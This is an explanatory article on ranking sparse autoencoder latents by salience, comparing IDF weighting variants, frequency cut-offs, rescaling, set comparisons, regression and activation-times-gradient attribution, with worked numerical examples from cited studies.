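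This suggests that the latents mark the current subject without having a fixed meaning, although Sun and colleagues can't rule out a general meaning that is hard to describe. If they are right, a latent with a vague label such as "lists of related items" may mark the subject the reader wants to know about. Removing the latent loses that information, but keeping it with the same label for every text doesn't convey the information either.

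Nullspace latents give clearer evidence that the model uses a dense signal. Removing the direction of one, latent 14325, changed the certainty of the model's next-token predictions much more than removing randomly chosen latents did. The effect shrank when Sun and colleagues held fixed the model's normalisation step, which rescales its vectors, so the latent seems to act through that step. Removing other latents in the class had almost no effect. Across all six classes, Sun and colleagues explain fewer than half of the dense latents they studied, and they suspect that some of the rest are noisy mixtures of rarer ones.

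A latent can therefore play a role in the model's computation and still be uninformative about a text. Ranking by influence might still put such latents at the top of the list. If latent 14325 affects the model's certainty in texts on every subject, it could rank highly for all of them without helping the reader see what any one of them is about.

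## What does inverse document frequency change in the list?

Inverse document frequency (IDF) weighting moves common latents down the list. It multiplies each latent's score by a weight that is smaller the more texts in a reference collection activate that latent.

Search researchers devised the weight for words. *A Fisher's exact test justification of the TF-IDF term-weighting scheme* (Sheridan, Ahmed and Farooque, 2025) traces its history to 1957, when Luhn scored words by how often they occur in a document. But this method gives the highest scores to stop words such as "the". In 1972 Karen Spärck Jones proposed a weight based on how few documents contain a word, and a year later Salton and Yang multiplied it by the word count. The product is high for a word that occurs often in one document and appears in few others. For latents, the activation replaces the word count.

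Park and colleagues use this version of the weight for latent *i*:

$$\mathrm{idf}(i) = \log\frac{N}{1 + \mathrm{df}(i)}$$

Here *N* is the number of texts in the reference collection and df(*i*) is the number of those texts on which latent *i* is active. The 1 prevents division by zero when a latent is active on none of them. In a collection of 1,000 texts, using natural logarithms, a latent active on 10 texts gets a weight of 4.51, one active on 500 gets 0.69, and one active on all of them gets almost zero.

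The logarithm keeps rare latents from dominating the ranking. In a collection of 8.84 million passages, a latent that is active on 100 passages has about two and a half times the weight of one that is active on 100,000. Without the logarithm, it would have about 1,000 times the weight. Halving the document frequency always adds the same amount to the weight, about 0.69 with the natural logarithm, whether the count falls from 8 million to 4 million or from 200 to 100. The base doesn't affect the ranking, because changing it multiplies every weight by the same number.

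IDF began as a rule of thumb, and several researchers have since tried to derive it. Sheridan and colleagues use Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability that a word would be at least this concentrated in one document by chance. In the simplest case they treat, all documents have the same length, and any document that contains the word contains nothing else. A word drawn at random from the collection is then the word in question with probability df/*N*. If the collection is very large, *n* random draws all produce it with a probability of about (df/*N*)ⁿ, and

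$$-\log\left(\frac{\mathrm{df}}{N}\right)^{n} = n\,\log\frac{N}{\mathrm{df}}$$

The right-hand side is the word count times IDF, so a high score means that chance is unlikely to have produced the document. Sheridan and colleagues stress that these conditions are idealised. Latents fit them even less well, because *n* counts occurrences and an activation of 0.9 isn't nine-tenths of an occurrence. An IDF-weighted activation is therefore still a rule of thumb.

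### Versions of the formula

Other versions of IDF differ mainly in how they treat very common latents. According to Sheridan and colleagues, the version Spärck Jones published in 1972 was equivalent to log(*N*/df) + 1, so a word that appears in every document keeps a weight of 1.

Yang and colleagues use the same formula as Park and colleagues but replace negative weights with zero. This affects only latents that are active on every text in the collection. The difference is negligible in a collection of 8.84 million passages, where such a latent would otherwise get a weight of about −0.0000001. It matters slightly more in small collections. When Yang and colleagues match the columns of two tables, they count document frequency only over the columns of the target table. If there are ten, a latent active on all of them would otherwise get −0.10.

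Clavié and colleagues take their IDF from BM25, the search formula:

$$\mathrm{idf}_{\mathrm{BM25}}(i) = \log\frac{N - \mathrm{df}(i) + 0.5}{\mathrm{df}(i) + 0.5}$$

This weight compares the number of texts where the latent is inactive with the number where it is active. It is zero when the latent is active on half the texts and negative when it is active on more. The table gives both weights for a collection of 8.84 million passages.

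| Passages on which the latent is active | log(*N* / (1 + df)) | BM25 version |
|---|---|---|
| One passage | 15.30 | 15.59 |
| 0.1% | 6.91 | 6.91 |
| 1% | 4.61 | 4.60 |
| 10% | 2.30 | 2.20 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| 90% | 0.11 | −2.20 |
| 99.9% | 0.001 | −6.91 |

The two versions are nearly identical for latents that are active on less than a tenth of passages. For latents active on more than half of passages, the BM25 version gives a negative weight, so the more strongly such a latent responds to a text, the lower it ranks. This only moves common latents to the bottom of a list meant for a reader, but it can harm search, because a passage would lose points for sharing a common latent with the query. Adding 1 to the fraction inside the logarithm gives log((*N* + 1)/(df + 0.5)), which is never negative.

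Token-level SAEs can have many latents that appear in more than half of all texts. In the idealised SAE with 32,768 latents and a Zipfian distribution, a latent active on more than 0.7 per cent of tokens appears in over half of all 100-token texts, and about 210 latents are that common. With 1,000-token texts, about 2,100 latents appear in over half.

### The passage about the 1960s

Park and colleagues print five of the latents for their passage about American incomes and prices, with scores before and after weighting. They don't give the weights, but dividing each weighted score by the raw one recovers them. The formula then gives each latent's document frequency, assuming natural logarithms and 8.84 million passages. The last three columns of the table are calculated from the printed scores in this way.

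| Latent | Raw | Weighted | Implied weight | Implied share | Implied passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8983, financial and social benchmarks of 1960 | 0.903 | 5.801 | 6.42 | 0.16% | 14,300 |
| 21047, income-related finance | 0.256 | 1.623 | 6.34 | 0.18% | 15,600 |
| 20216, culture and fashion of the 1960s and 70s | 0.296 | 1.583 | 5.35 | 0.48% | 42,000 |
| 3486, encyclopedic prose | 0.555 | 0.981 | 1.77 | 17% | 1.5 million |
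| 8033, definitions | 4.943 | 0.00 | 0.001 or less | at least 99.9% | at least 8.83 million |

It seems reasonable to assume the logarithms are natural, because with base 10 the benchmarks latent would be active on only two or three passages, while the average latent in this SAE is active on about 11,500.

Weighting moves the definitions latent from first place among the five to last. The latent for encyclopedic prose drops from third to fourth, behind two latents with about half its activation. Of those two, the latent for income now ranks above the one for culture and fashion because it is rarer, even though its activation is weaker. The top three latents now all concern the passage's subject.

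The benchmarks latent ranks first more because weighting removes the definitions latent than because it is rare itself. It was already second of the five before weighting, so deleting the definitions latent by hand would also have put it first. Its activation is 3.1 times that of the culture latent before weighting and 3.7 times after. More generally, IDF affects very common latents much more than moderately common ones. Latents that are active on between 0.1 and 1 per cent of passages all have weights between 4.6 and 6.9, so a latent in this range that is at least one and a half times as strong as another will outrank it regardless of their frequencies.

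The ranking for this passage depends on the version of inverse document frequency. The 1972 version adds 1 to each weight, which increases a latent's weighted score by its raw activation. The benchmarks latent would then score 6.70, and the definitions latent would come second at 4.94, far ahead of the income and culture latents at 1.88 each. With the BM25 version, the definitions latent would score −34 or lower, while the other four would keep their order and nearly the same scores.

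Park and colleagues chose this passage as an illustration, so it can't show how often weighting helps. Yang and colleagues provide broader evidence from 2,315 pairs of items that their method had matched correctly, such as a column and its counterpart in another table. They calculated how much each latent contributed to the similarity between the two items. One latent, labelled "mathematical or programming notation", is active on 99 per cent of tokens in the Pile, a large collection of varied text. It was among the five largest contributors in 99 per cent of the pairs without weights, and in none with IDF. Latents that are active on more than 1 per cent of Pile tokens supplied between 56 and 91 per cent of the similarity without weights, depending on the task, and at most 6 per cent with them.

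These figures exaggerate what would happen to the list for a single text. Computing the similarity between two items multiplies their weighted activations, so each latent's weight counts twice. A latent with a weight of 0.1 keeps a tenth of its score in a list but only a hundredth of its contribution to a match, before Yang and colleagues rescale the total. The figures also leave out the incorrect matches. Yang and colleagues examined a sample of those separately.

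### Combining IDF with pooling

With a token-level SAE, the effect of IDF also depends on the pooling method. In the earlier example of a 100-token text, latents A, B and C have summed activations of 40, 12 and 30, so A leads the unweighted list. Suppose A is active on about 90 per cent of texts in the reference collection, B on 0.25 per cent and C on 5 per cent. Their IDF weights are then about 0.1, 6 and 3.

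| | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 40 | 12 | 30 | A, C, B |
| Weight × sum | 4 | 72 | 90 | C, B, A |
| Weight × square root of sum | 0.6 | 20.8 | 16.4 | B, C, A |

IDF ranks A last with or without the square root. But taking the root affects the order just as squaring the IDF weights would, which is enough to put B ahead of C. That order is wrong if C represents the subject and B responds to an unusual word that happens to occur twice.

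### Very rare latents

Only the size of the collection limits how much IDF rewards rarity. In MS MARCO, a latent that is active on a single passage gets a weight of 15.30. On the passage about the 1960s, such a latent would need an activation of only 0.38 to tie with the benchmarks latent, which has an activation of 0.903. Activations in this SAE can be as low as 0.256, the income latent's value, and a single-passage latent with that activation would score 3.92 and rank second.

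A very weak activation may mean that the text contains a trace of some concept, or it may be noise in how the SAE reconstructs the vector. IDF multiplies the activation by the same large number in either case. Park and colleagues also had a language model label each latent from up to 30 of the passages that activate it most, so there is little evidence for the label of a latent that is active on only one passage.

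IDF may have raised the odd entries in the list for the sunburn and typhoid links. After weighting, the latents for Reston, llamas and foreclosure score between 1.43 and 1.54, about half the top entry's 3.15. Park and colleagues print only the weighted scores for this list, so these latents could be moderately rare with moderate activations, or very rare with activations as low as 0.1. The raw scores would show whether they would have ranked as high without IDF. The list also shows the benefit of weighting, since its last two entries are "Informative and descriptive prose across topics" at 0.79 and another definitions label at 0.00.

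### Generic latents that remain

IDF can also leave a generic latent at the top of the list. For the pathogen query, SimLM wrongly retrieved a passage about immune responses, and the top latent in that passage's list is labelled "Definitions of concepts involving multiple components or functions", with a score of 3.86. The latents for the immune system (2.93), single-celled organisms (2.93) and pathogens (2.84) rank below it.

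The definitions latent here can't be active on nearly every passage, or its score would be close to zero. Its raw activation isn't given. If it were 4.94, as for the definitions latent in the 1960s passage, the implied weight would be 0.78 and the latent would be active on about 46 per cent of passages. If it were 2, the share would be about 15 per cent. The latent is common in either case, but IDF lowers a latent's score only gradually as the latent becomes more common, and a strong activation can make up for a low weight.

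The same label appears in the query's list under a different number, 4166 instead of 8306. One of the numbers may be a misprint. If not, the SAE has at least three latents with labels about definitions, including the one for the 1960s passage, which would help explain why one of them stays in the list after the weighting. IDF depends on how often each latent is active, not on how often a concept occurs. Suppose every passage contains some concept, and the SAE divides it among ten latents that are each active on a different tenth of the passages. Each of the ten has a weight of 2.30, whereas a single latent for the concept would have a weight of zero.

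It's also possible that the label is right. The passage explains that an organism's defense against pathogens depends on its ability to mount immune responses, which is close to a definition. A text's form can set it apart from most of the collection just as its subject can, and IDF doesn't distinguish between the two.

A latent's weight is the same in every list, so its weighted scores can be compared across texts. The pathogen latent scores 3.66 on the correct passage and 2.84 on the wrong one, so its activation is 1.3 times as strong on the correct passage. Within a list, weighted scores don't show which of two latents has the stronger activation, because their weights can differ. The latents for the immune system and single-celled organisms have almost identical weighted scores on the wrong passage, but one of them could have a much stronger activation and a lower weight.

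### Which texts to count

IDF measures rarity in a particular collection, so changing the collection can change the order. Suppose someone compares the passage about the 1960s with 1,000 passages about American prices in various decades instead of with MS MARCO. If the benchmarks latent is active on 900 of these and the latent for culture and fashion on 100, their weighted scores become 0.09 and 0.68, and the culture latent now ranks higher. The new list shows how the passage differs from other passages about prices, rather than from web text in general as the MS MARCO list does.

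Yang and colleagues tested the choice of collection on mathematical problems. Their method takes a problem written in Lean 4, a language for computer-checked proofs, and looks for the same problem in another such system, Metamath. They normally count document frequency over the candidate Metamath statements, which gave a mean reciprocal rank of 0.661. The score fell to 0.588 when they counted over 3,000 theorems from Metamath's library instead, and to 0.190 when they used the Pile. For a third system, HOL Light, the scores were 0.898 with the candidates, 0.906 with library entries and 0.588 with the Pile.

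Frequencies from the Pile did worse than those from the matched collection on every task they tried. They explain that the Pile's frequencies don't show which latents are generic for the two systems. For example, a latent for Metamath's notation would presumably be rare in the Pile but active on practically every Metamath statement. The Pile's frequencies would therefore give it a high weight, even though it can't distinguish one statement from another.

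Some of the gap may arise because the Pile frequencies are shares of tokens, whereas the other two collections provide counts of whole statements. The library results are more informative on this point, since Yang and colleagues processed the library entries in the same way as the test statements. Before running that test, they decided that a drop of more than 0.05 would count as a limitation of the method, and the drop for Metamath was larger.

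The size of the collection matters less than its content, at least for latents that aren't extremely rare. If a latent is active on 1 per cent of texts, a random sample of 10,000 will contain about 100 of them, give or take 10, and the weight will be off by about 0.1. The weight of a latent active on one text in 10,000 is harder to estimate. The sample has a 37 per cent chance of containing no such text, which gives a weight of 9.21, while a sample containing three gives 7.82. A small collection also lowers the maximum weight. With 1,000 texts, a latent active on one of them gets 6.21 instead of 15.30, so stray activations distort the list less.

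### What counts as active

Document frequency, and therefore a latent's weight, also depends on the threshold above which the latent counts as active. Park and colleagues use the same threshold for all latents. A latent might have an activation of 5 on one text in a hundred and 0.3 on the rest. With a threshold of 0.2, it is active on every text and its weight is zero. With a threshold of 1, its weight is 4.6, and it can rank first for the texts on which it is strong. Keeping only the strongest latents for each text before counting, as Han and colleagues do with images, has an effect similar to raising the threshold.

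For token-level SAEs, the length of the reference texts also affects the weights, because a longer text gives each latent more chances to be active. If a latent is active on one token in 10,000, and its activations are spread at random, it will appear in about 1 per cent of 100-token texts and 9.5 per cent of 1,000-token texts. Its weight is 4.6 with the shorter texts and 2.4 with the longer ones. Splitting long documents into passages before counting therefore raises the weights, even though the words are the same.

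Counting tokens instead of texts would avoid this. In 1990 Kwok introduced such a weight for words, inverse collection frequency, which is the logarithm of the total number of words in a collection divided by the number of times the word occurs. The statistical argument of Sheridan and colleagues fits this weight better than it fits IDF, because it needs fewer idealised conditions. But inverse collection frequency ignores how a latent's activations are spread across texts. A latent that is active on 1,000 tokens of one long document gets the same weight as a latent that is active on one token in each of 1,000 documents, although the first latent distinguishes its document much more clearly.

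### Limiting the weight of rare latents

Several simple changes can stop very rare latents from rising too far. A minimum document frequency removes latents that are active on too few texts. A cap keeps them in the list but limits their weight. Replacing the 1 in the formula's denominator with a larger number gradually lowers the weight of rare latents and barely affects common ones. The table shows the effect of each change on MS MARCO, with limits chosen for illustration. The last column gives the activation at which a latent with the highest possible weight would tie with the benchmarks latent.

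| Rule | Highest possible weight | Activation needed |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 15.30 | 0.38 |
| Active on at least 100 passages | 11.38 | 0.51 |
| 1,000 in the denominator instead of 1 | 9.09 | 0.63 |
| Weight capped at 7 | 7.00 | 0.83 |

A minimum document frequency removes rare latents even when their activation is strong, and in a passage about an obscure subject, such a latent may be the most useful one. A cap of 7 gives the same inverse document frequency to every latent that is active on less than 0.09 per cent of passages, so activation alone decides their order. The larger denominator avoids both problems, but someone still has to choose the number.

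Neither Park and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues tested a minimum document frequency or a capped weight. Park and colleagues did store only a limited number of strongly active latents for each passage in their search index, which may remove some stray activations. They varied the limit to balance search quality against the amount of computation, not to see whether it makes the list more useful to a reader.

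Requiring a minimum activation instead would remove weak responses directly, but weak responses aren't always noise. In the 1960s passage, a minimum of 0.3 would remove the latents for income and for culture and fashion, which rank second and third in the weighted list.

Limiting the weights of rare latents also doesn't help with the common ones. IDF depends only on whether a latent is active on other texts, not how strongly. If the definitions latent had an activation of about 5 on most passages and 20 on a glossary, its weighted score on the glossary would still be at most 0.02, even though an activation four times the usual level is probably the most distinctive thing about that text.

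## What other rules can pick the most salient latents?

IDF doesn't pick out the definitions latent, even though that latent activates unusually strongly on the glossary. A rule that compares each latent's activation with its usual range would pick it out. Other rules compare the text with a chosen set of texts or estimate how much each latent affects the model's output.

### Frequency cut-offs

The simplest alternative to IDF is to drop every latent that is active on more than a share *c* of the reference collection and rank the others by activation:

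$$s_i = \begin{cases} z_i & \text{if } \mathrm{df}(i)/N \le c \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The list then shows the strongest latents that aren't common. With *c* at 10 per cent, the latents for definitions and for encyclopedic prose drop out of the list for the passage about the 1960s. The top three are then the latents for 1960 benchmarks, for culture and fashion, and for income, in that order. IDF gives the same three but puts income second.

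A cut-off can also remove a generic latent that IDF still ranks first. A 10 per cent cut-off would probably drop the definitions latent that tops the weighted list for the passage about immune responses.

The weakness of this rule is its hard cutoff, since a latent active on 9.9 per cent of texts keeps its whole score and one active on 10.1 per cent loses all of it. Raising *c* to 20 per cent brings encyclopedic prose back into the 1960s list, in second place. With a token-level SAE, longer texts also make more latents count as common. The rule may also remove dense latents that mark the current subject.

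Public SAE browsers don't seem to document an automatic cut-off. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) describes the nearest thing, in a tool for examining text classifiers called SAEfarer. The tool lists latents in a table that users can rank and filter. One column gives each latent's activation rate, the share of texts in which at least one token activates it, so users can see which latents are common and skip them.

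### Rescaling each latent

Activations of different latents may have very different ranges. Dividing each activation by the largest one that latent reaches anywhere in the reference collection, *M_i*, puts them on a common scale:

$$s_i = \frac{z_i}{M_i}$$

A score near 1 means that the text activates the latent about as strongly as any text does. Suppose the definitions latent reaches its maximum of 20 on a glossary, and the benchmarks latent has a maximum of 1.2. On the passage about the 1960s, the definitions latent scores 0.25 and the benchmarks latent scores 0.75, so the benchmarks latent ranks first. The definitions latent scores 1 on the glossary. But if its maximum were 6 instead of 20, it would score 0.82 on the 1960s passage and rank first again. Rescaling lowers the rank of a common latent only when some texts activate it much more strongly than most do.

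The maximum also comes from a single text, so one odd passage can lower a latent's score on all the others. The 99th percentile of the latent's non-zero activations would be steadier. With either method, a latent that is active on only one passage scores 1 there, even if the activation is tiny, because the activation is divided by itself.

A percentile that counts every text, including those on which the latent is inactive, combines strength with rarity. Let *n_i(z)* be the number of texts on which latent *i* is at least as active as it is here. Then

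$$\log\frac{N}{n_i(z)} = \log\frac{N}{\mathrm{df}(i)} + \log\frac{\mathrm{df}(i)}{n_i(z)}$$

The first term on the right is IDF without the added 1, and the second measures how unusual this activation is for this latent. If half of the 8.84 million passages activate the definitions latent at least as strongly as the 1960s passage does, the latent scores only 0.69 on that passage. If only 1,000 passages activate it at least as strongly as the glossary does, it scores 9.09 on the glossary. The score handles the case that IDF misses, but it does worse than IDF on stray activations. A latent that is active on a single passage scores 16.0 there even if its activation is weak, whereas IDF multiplies the weight by the activation.

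Rescaling for ranking seems to be as poorly documented as cut-offs. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) use a latent's largest observed activation as a unit, but they do so to set how large a change to make in experiments on changing a model's output, rather than to rank latents.

### Comparing two sets of texts

Often the reader wants to know how one group of texts differs from another. Jiang and colleagues answer this by subtracting frequencies. If *p_i(A)* is the share of texts in set *A* that activate latent *i*, the score is

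$$\Delta_i = p_i(A) - p_i(B)$$

With more than two sets, they score each latent by its frequency in the target set minus its highest frequency in any other set. A latent that is active on 40 per cent of the target set, 38 per cent of one other set and 10 per cent of the rest scores only 2 points. This rule ranks latents unique to the target higher, but a latent that distinguishes the target from all but one similar set can rank low.

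Ranking latents by the ratio of their frequencies in the two sets, instead of the difference, can reverse their order. In the table below, one latent is common in both sets and the other is rare in both. The last row shows the difference divided by its standard error (the typical size of a chance fluctuation), assuming 1,000 texts per set.

| | Common latent | Rare latent |
|---|---|---|
| Share of set *A* | 40% | 2% |
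| Share of set *B* | 35% | 0.1% |
| Difference | 5 points | 1.9 points |
| Ratio | 1.14 | 20 |
| Difference in standard errors | 2.3 | 4.2 |

The difference ranks the common latent first because a rare latent can't have a large difference. A latent active on 2 per cent of *A* can score at most 2 percentage points. The ratio ranks the rare latent first, but it becomes unreliable when counts are small. A latent active on three texts in *A* and none in *B* has an infinite ratio. Adding 1 to each count reduces this ratio to 4 and the rare latent's ratio from 20 to 10.5.

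The rare latent ranks higher here when the gap is measured in standard errors, but this measures confidence that a difference exists, not its size. A gap of 2.3 standard errors is also weak evidence in a search over 65,536 latents, because about one in a hundred latents that don't differ between the sets would show a gap this large in favour of *A* by chance.

IDF is the logarithm of the ratio when *A* contains only the text the reader wants described and *B* is the reference collection. Every active latent then has *p_i(A)* = 1, so the ratio is *N*/df. The difference becomes 1 − df/*N*, which is 0.998 for the benchmarks latent, 0.995 for culture and fashion, and 0.83 for encyclopedic prose. Ranking by the difference puts the definitions latent at the bottom but barely separates moderately rare latents from very rare ones.

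Jiang and colleagues tested the method of subtracting frequencies on two collections with known differences. One contained movie descriptions labelled by genre, and the other contained a model's answers to the same questions in different tones. GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI, compared the top five latents with the known difference and gave 1 for the same meaning, 0.5 for a related one and 0 for an unrelated one. The average score was 0.75 for genres and 0.8 for tones.

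These scores are encouraging but coarse. An average of 0.75 could mean that half the matches were exact and half were related, or that three quarters were exact and a quarter were wrong. Some of the related matches are also quite indirect. For example, one top latent for an "organized" tone was "Q/A transition points in educational content".

They also compared real model outputs, such as the answers of Grok-4 and nine other models to 1,000 prompts. They relabelled the top 200 latents, had one language model condense them into at most ten hypotheses, and had another check every response for each property. Grok-4 clarified ambiguities 20 percentage points more often than the other models and invited further interaction 46 points more often. On average, the properties found this way differed more in frequency than those that language models proposed directly from the texts, and they cost between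 an eighth and half as much to find.

Text length alone can change how often a latent counts as present. Jiang and colleagues count a latent as present if more than one token activates it. If a latent activates at random on 1 per cent of tokens, it is present in 26 per cent of 100-token answers and 80 per cent of 300-token answers. A model that writes longer answers would therefore appear to express almost every concept more often. Checking the answers for the property a latent represents doesn't fully solve this, since longer answers also have more chances to contain it.

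### Predicting a class or a target

Kerrigan and colleagues rank latents by their relationship to a classifier's decisions. Their example model sorts news articles into world, sports, business, and science and technology. They trained an SAE with 6,144 latents on its token vectors, with eight latents active per token. For every latent, they take the articles that activate it and build a confusion matrix, a table that counts each combination of true and predicted class. The user picks a predicted class *a* and a true class *b*, and the score is

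$$s_i = \frac{\text{articles that activate } i \text{, have class } b \text{ and get prediction } a}{\text{articles that activate } i}$$

Setting *a* to "business" and *b* to "science and technology" gives a high rank to latents associated with that particular mistake. Either can also be set to "any", or to "different", which means every class except the one chosen for the other. Setting the prediction to "any" and the true class to "different" ranks latents by the error rate on the articles that activate them.

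Ranking latents by the percentage of their articles that the model misclassifies ignores how many articles each latent is active on. A latent that is active on two articles, both misclassified, scores 100 per cent. Another that is active on 400 articles, of which the model misclassifies 120, scores 30 per cent, although it accompanies 60 times as many errors. The ranking also ignores how strongly a latent responds, which Kerrigan and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation because weak activations tend to be noisier. One of their latents responds most strongly to the Space Shuttle but also responds, more weakly, to a sentence in which "shuttled" has nothing to do with space.

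Five PhD students tried the tool for half an hour each on the news classifier and generally found the rankings helpful and clear. Most also asked for a list of all the latents active on a given text, which the tool didn't provide. Five people with relevant expertise can reveal problems in an interface but can't establish that this ranking is better than another.

Movva, Peng and colleagues use a similar idea to find out what predicts an outcome, such as which headlines get more clicks. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025), they train an SAE on text embeddings and then fit a regression that predicts the outcome *y* from all the latents at once:

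$$\min_{\beta}\; \frac{1}{N}\lVert y - Z\beta \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |\beta_i|$$

Each row of *Z* contains one text's activations, and β*_i* is the weight of latent *i*. The last term penalises weights, which sets most of them to exactly zero. λ is adjusted until the desired number of latents remains. The regression accounts for overlap between latents, unlike scoring each latent separately. If two latents are active on nearly the same texts, the regression may keep one and drop the other, so a dropped latent may still be related to the outcome.

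The method generated 20 hypotheses for each of three datasets: headlines, restaurant reviews and US congressional speeches. GPT-4o-mini checked new texts for the concepts in the labels, and a second regression tested whether each concept still predicted the outcome when the others were included. Of the 60 hypotheses, 45 were statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests, compared with 24, 23 and 20 for three other methods. The best version without an SAE produced 30 significant hypotheses.

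This is stronger evidence than a match with the training data, because the test used new texts and relied on the wording of the labels instead of the activations. Some hypotheses still overlapped, as the significant ones for headlines include both a reference to being surprised or shocked and a surprising action or outcome.

The outcome can be almost anything that comes with the texts. *Position* (2025), an overview of SAEs as tools for discovery, gives the example of human judgments of chatbot answers, where latents helped show that people often preferred toxic answers. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) adds other variables to the selection step. For example, if popular headlines are mostly about celebrities, a researcher could control for topic and look for features of the wording that are associated with popularity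 among headlines on the same topic.

These methods choose latents for a whole dataset, but the weights can also rank the latents of one text. Multiplying each activation by its weight, *β_i z_i*, gives that latent's contribution to the predicted outcome. For a headline, the ranking would show which latents raise or lower its predicted clicks. It would leave out anything unrelated to clicks, perhaps including the headline's subject.

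### Activation times gradient

The same multiplication works for a language model, except that a latent's weight depends on the text. Suppose a model reads a passage about precipitation and answers "What causes precipitation to fall?" with "gravity". To rank latents by their influence on this answer, we first choose a number *F* to represent it, such as the score the model gives the word "gravity". We then run the model on the text to get *F* and the activations.

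Then work backwards through the layers from *F* to the internal vector *x* that the SAE reads. This calculation, called backpropagation, gives the gradient, which is the rate at which *F* would change if each number in *x* increased slightly. Since latent *i* contributes to the vector along its decoder direction *d_i*, its own rate of change is the dot product

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial z_i} = d_i \cdot \nabla_x F$$

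Removing the latent lowers its activation by *z_i* units. Multiplying the rate per unit by the number of units estimates the total effect:

$$F(z) - F(z \text{ without } i) \;\approx\; z_i\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial z_i}$$

A latent with an activation of 5 and a gradient of 0.02 gets a score of 5 × 0.02 = 0.10. Another with an activation of 0.9 and a gradient of 0.8 gets 0.72, so it ranks higher even though its activation is much lower. One backward pass gives the scores of all latents, whereas removing them one at a time requires a separate run of the model for each.

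The estimate is exact only if *F* changes at a constant rate as the activation falls to zero. Suppose *F* rises until the activation reaches 1 and then levels off. At an activation of 3, the gradient is zero, so the latent scores zero even though removing it would lower *F*.

In a regression, the gradient is constant, so activation times gradient is *β_i z_i*. The gradient is also constant for search models that score a match with the dot product of two embeddings. If *q* is the query's embedding, removing latent *i* from the passage's embedding lowers the match score by exactly *z_i(d_i · q)*. Anyone with the two embeddings and the SAE could therefore test, without using a gradient, whether a latent for the immune system explains a failed search.

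### Strong latents and influential ones

Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Input Activations*, tested how different the two rankings are. Their method, GradSAE, multiplies activation by gradient at each token, averages the products over all tokens and keeps only latents with a positive result. They justify it with an approximation that starts from the state where the latent is removed, but the formula takes the gradient at the text's actual activations. The approximation and the formula agree only where *F* is nearly linear, so the experiments matter more than the derivation.

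They used an SAE with about 131,000 latents at layer 9 of the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B. The texts came from SQuAD, a dataset of passages of about 120 words, each with several questions that the passage answers verbatim. They kept only the questions that the model answered correctly, removed the top latents from every token and counted how many answers still matched exactly. For comparison, they ranked the latents by mean activation. In the last row, they removed half the average number of active latents.

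| Latents removed | Correct after removing the strongest | Correct after removing the most influential |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.8% | 80.5% |
| 10 | 91.8% | 51.2% |
| 20 | 85.5% | 39.5% |
| 30 | 75.4% | 37.8% |
| About 51 | 53.4% | 30.6% |

Removing the ten latents with the highest gradient scores reduced accuracy slightly more than removing the 51 with the highest activations. Removing the latents at the bottom of either ranking left at least 98 per cent of the answers correct. The gap between the two rankings was larger at deeper layers. At layer 31, removing half the latents left 69.5 per cent of answers correct when Shu and colleagues chose them by activation and 6.5 per cent when they chose by gradient. With an SAE for Llama 3 8B, the gap was smaller, at 65.7 per cent for activation and 48.6 per cent for gradient.

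On average, only 18.06 per cent of the 51 strongest latents were also among the 51 most influential, so a list of the strongest latents is a poor substitute for a list of the most influential. The low overlap doesn't show that strong latents are less influential than others. Two random halves of the same 103 latents would share 50 per cent, but the lists draw on every token in the prompt, and these tokens together probably activate many more than 103 latents. The overlap expected by chance is therefore lower than 50 per cent.

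Shu and colleagues computed the gradient for the same answer they then tried to disrupt, so the experiment favours the gradient. It is good evidence that the gradient finds latents the answer depends on, but no evidence that those latents describe the passage better.

A second experiment shows how limited this control is. Shu and colleagues replaced the top latents for one question with those for another question about the same passage, to see whether the model would answer the other question. The best results, both from replacing ten latents, were 8.0 per cent exact matches when ranking latents by gradient and 4.6 per cent when ranking them by activation. Replacing more latents made the results worse, probably because the model's output became less coherent.

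Earlier work suggests why activation is a weak guide to influence. In *Features that Make a Difference*, Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024) added random vectors to GPT-2's internal vectors and measured how much its predictions changed. The length of the added vector correlated only weakly with the change, and the effects of equally long vectors could differ by a factor of up to 1,000, depending on direction. A latent's activation likewise measures the length of its contribution but not how sensitive the model is to that contribution's direction.

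Olmo and colleagues used the gradient earlier, when selecting which of the SAE's latents are active. Their version of TopK adds a multiple of activation times the absolute gradient to each candidate's activation before keeping the *k* largest. A weakly active latent can then be kept if the model is sensitive to it, displacing a stronger one before any later ranking rule is applied.

### A different list for every question

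A gradient is computed for a particular output, so a text's influence ranking depends on which output is chosen. The passage about precipitation also comes with a question about the main forms other than drizzle, rain, snow, sleet and hail, and the answer is "graupel". A latent for physical forces might rank first when the output is "gravity", and a latent for types of weather when it is "graupel".

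Shu and colleagues measured how much the lists change between questions about the same passage. The top halves overlapped by 89.91 per cent when latents were ranked by mean activation and by 50.46 per cent when they were ranked by activation times gradient. The activation lists differ slightly because the model reads the question along with the passage. The gradient lists change more, which is useful for explaining one answer but a drawback for producing a single description of the passage.

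Olmo and colleagues use a more general output, the model's error in predicting the next token, which exists for any text. Summed over a passage, this error could be used to rank latents by how much they help the model predict the passage's own words. This ranking would need no question about the passage, but it would measure only help with prediction, so a latent that helps the model predict commas and word endings could rank above one for the passage's subject.

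A latent's influence can also be negative. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026) removed latents and measured the change in the probability of the model's preferred next token. In that study, 46 per cent of the measured changes were negative, meaning that the token became more likely without the latent. GradSAE discards such latents. A list sorted by absolute influence would include them, but the reader would need to know which latents supported the answer and which opposed it.

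A list of only positive influences would miss latents that lower the probability of an output, as an example from Guo and colleagues shows. Gemma 2 9B continues "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" with a probability of 0.349. A statistical method ranked the latents using only activations and outputs. Removing its top-ranked latent barely changed the probability, while removing the 23rd raised it to 0.403, although the removed vector was only a quarter as long. The gradient predicted both results closely. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their main results, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

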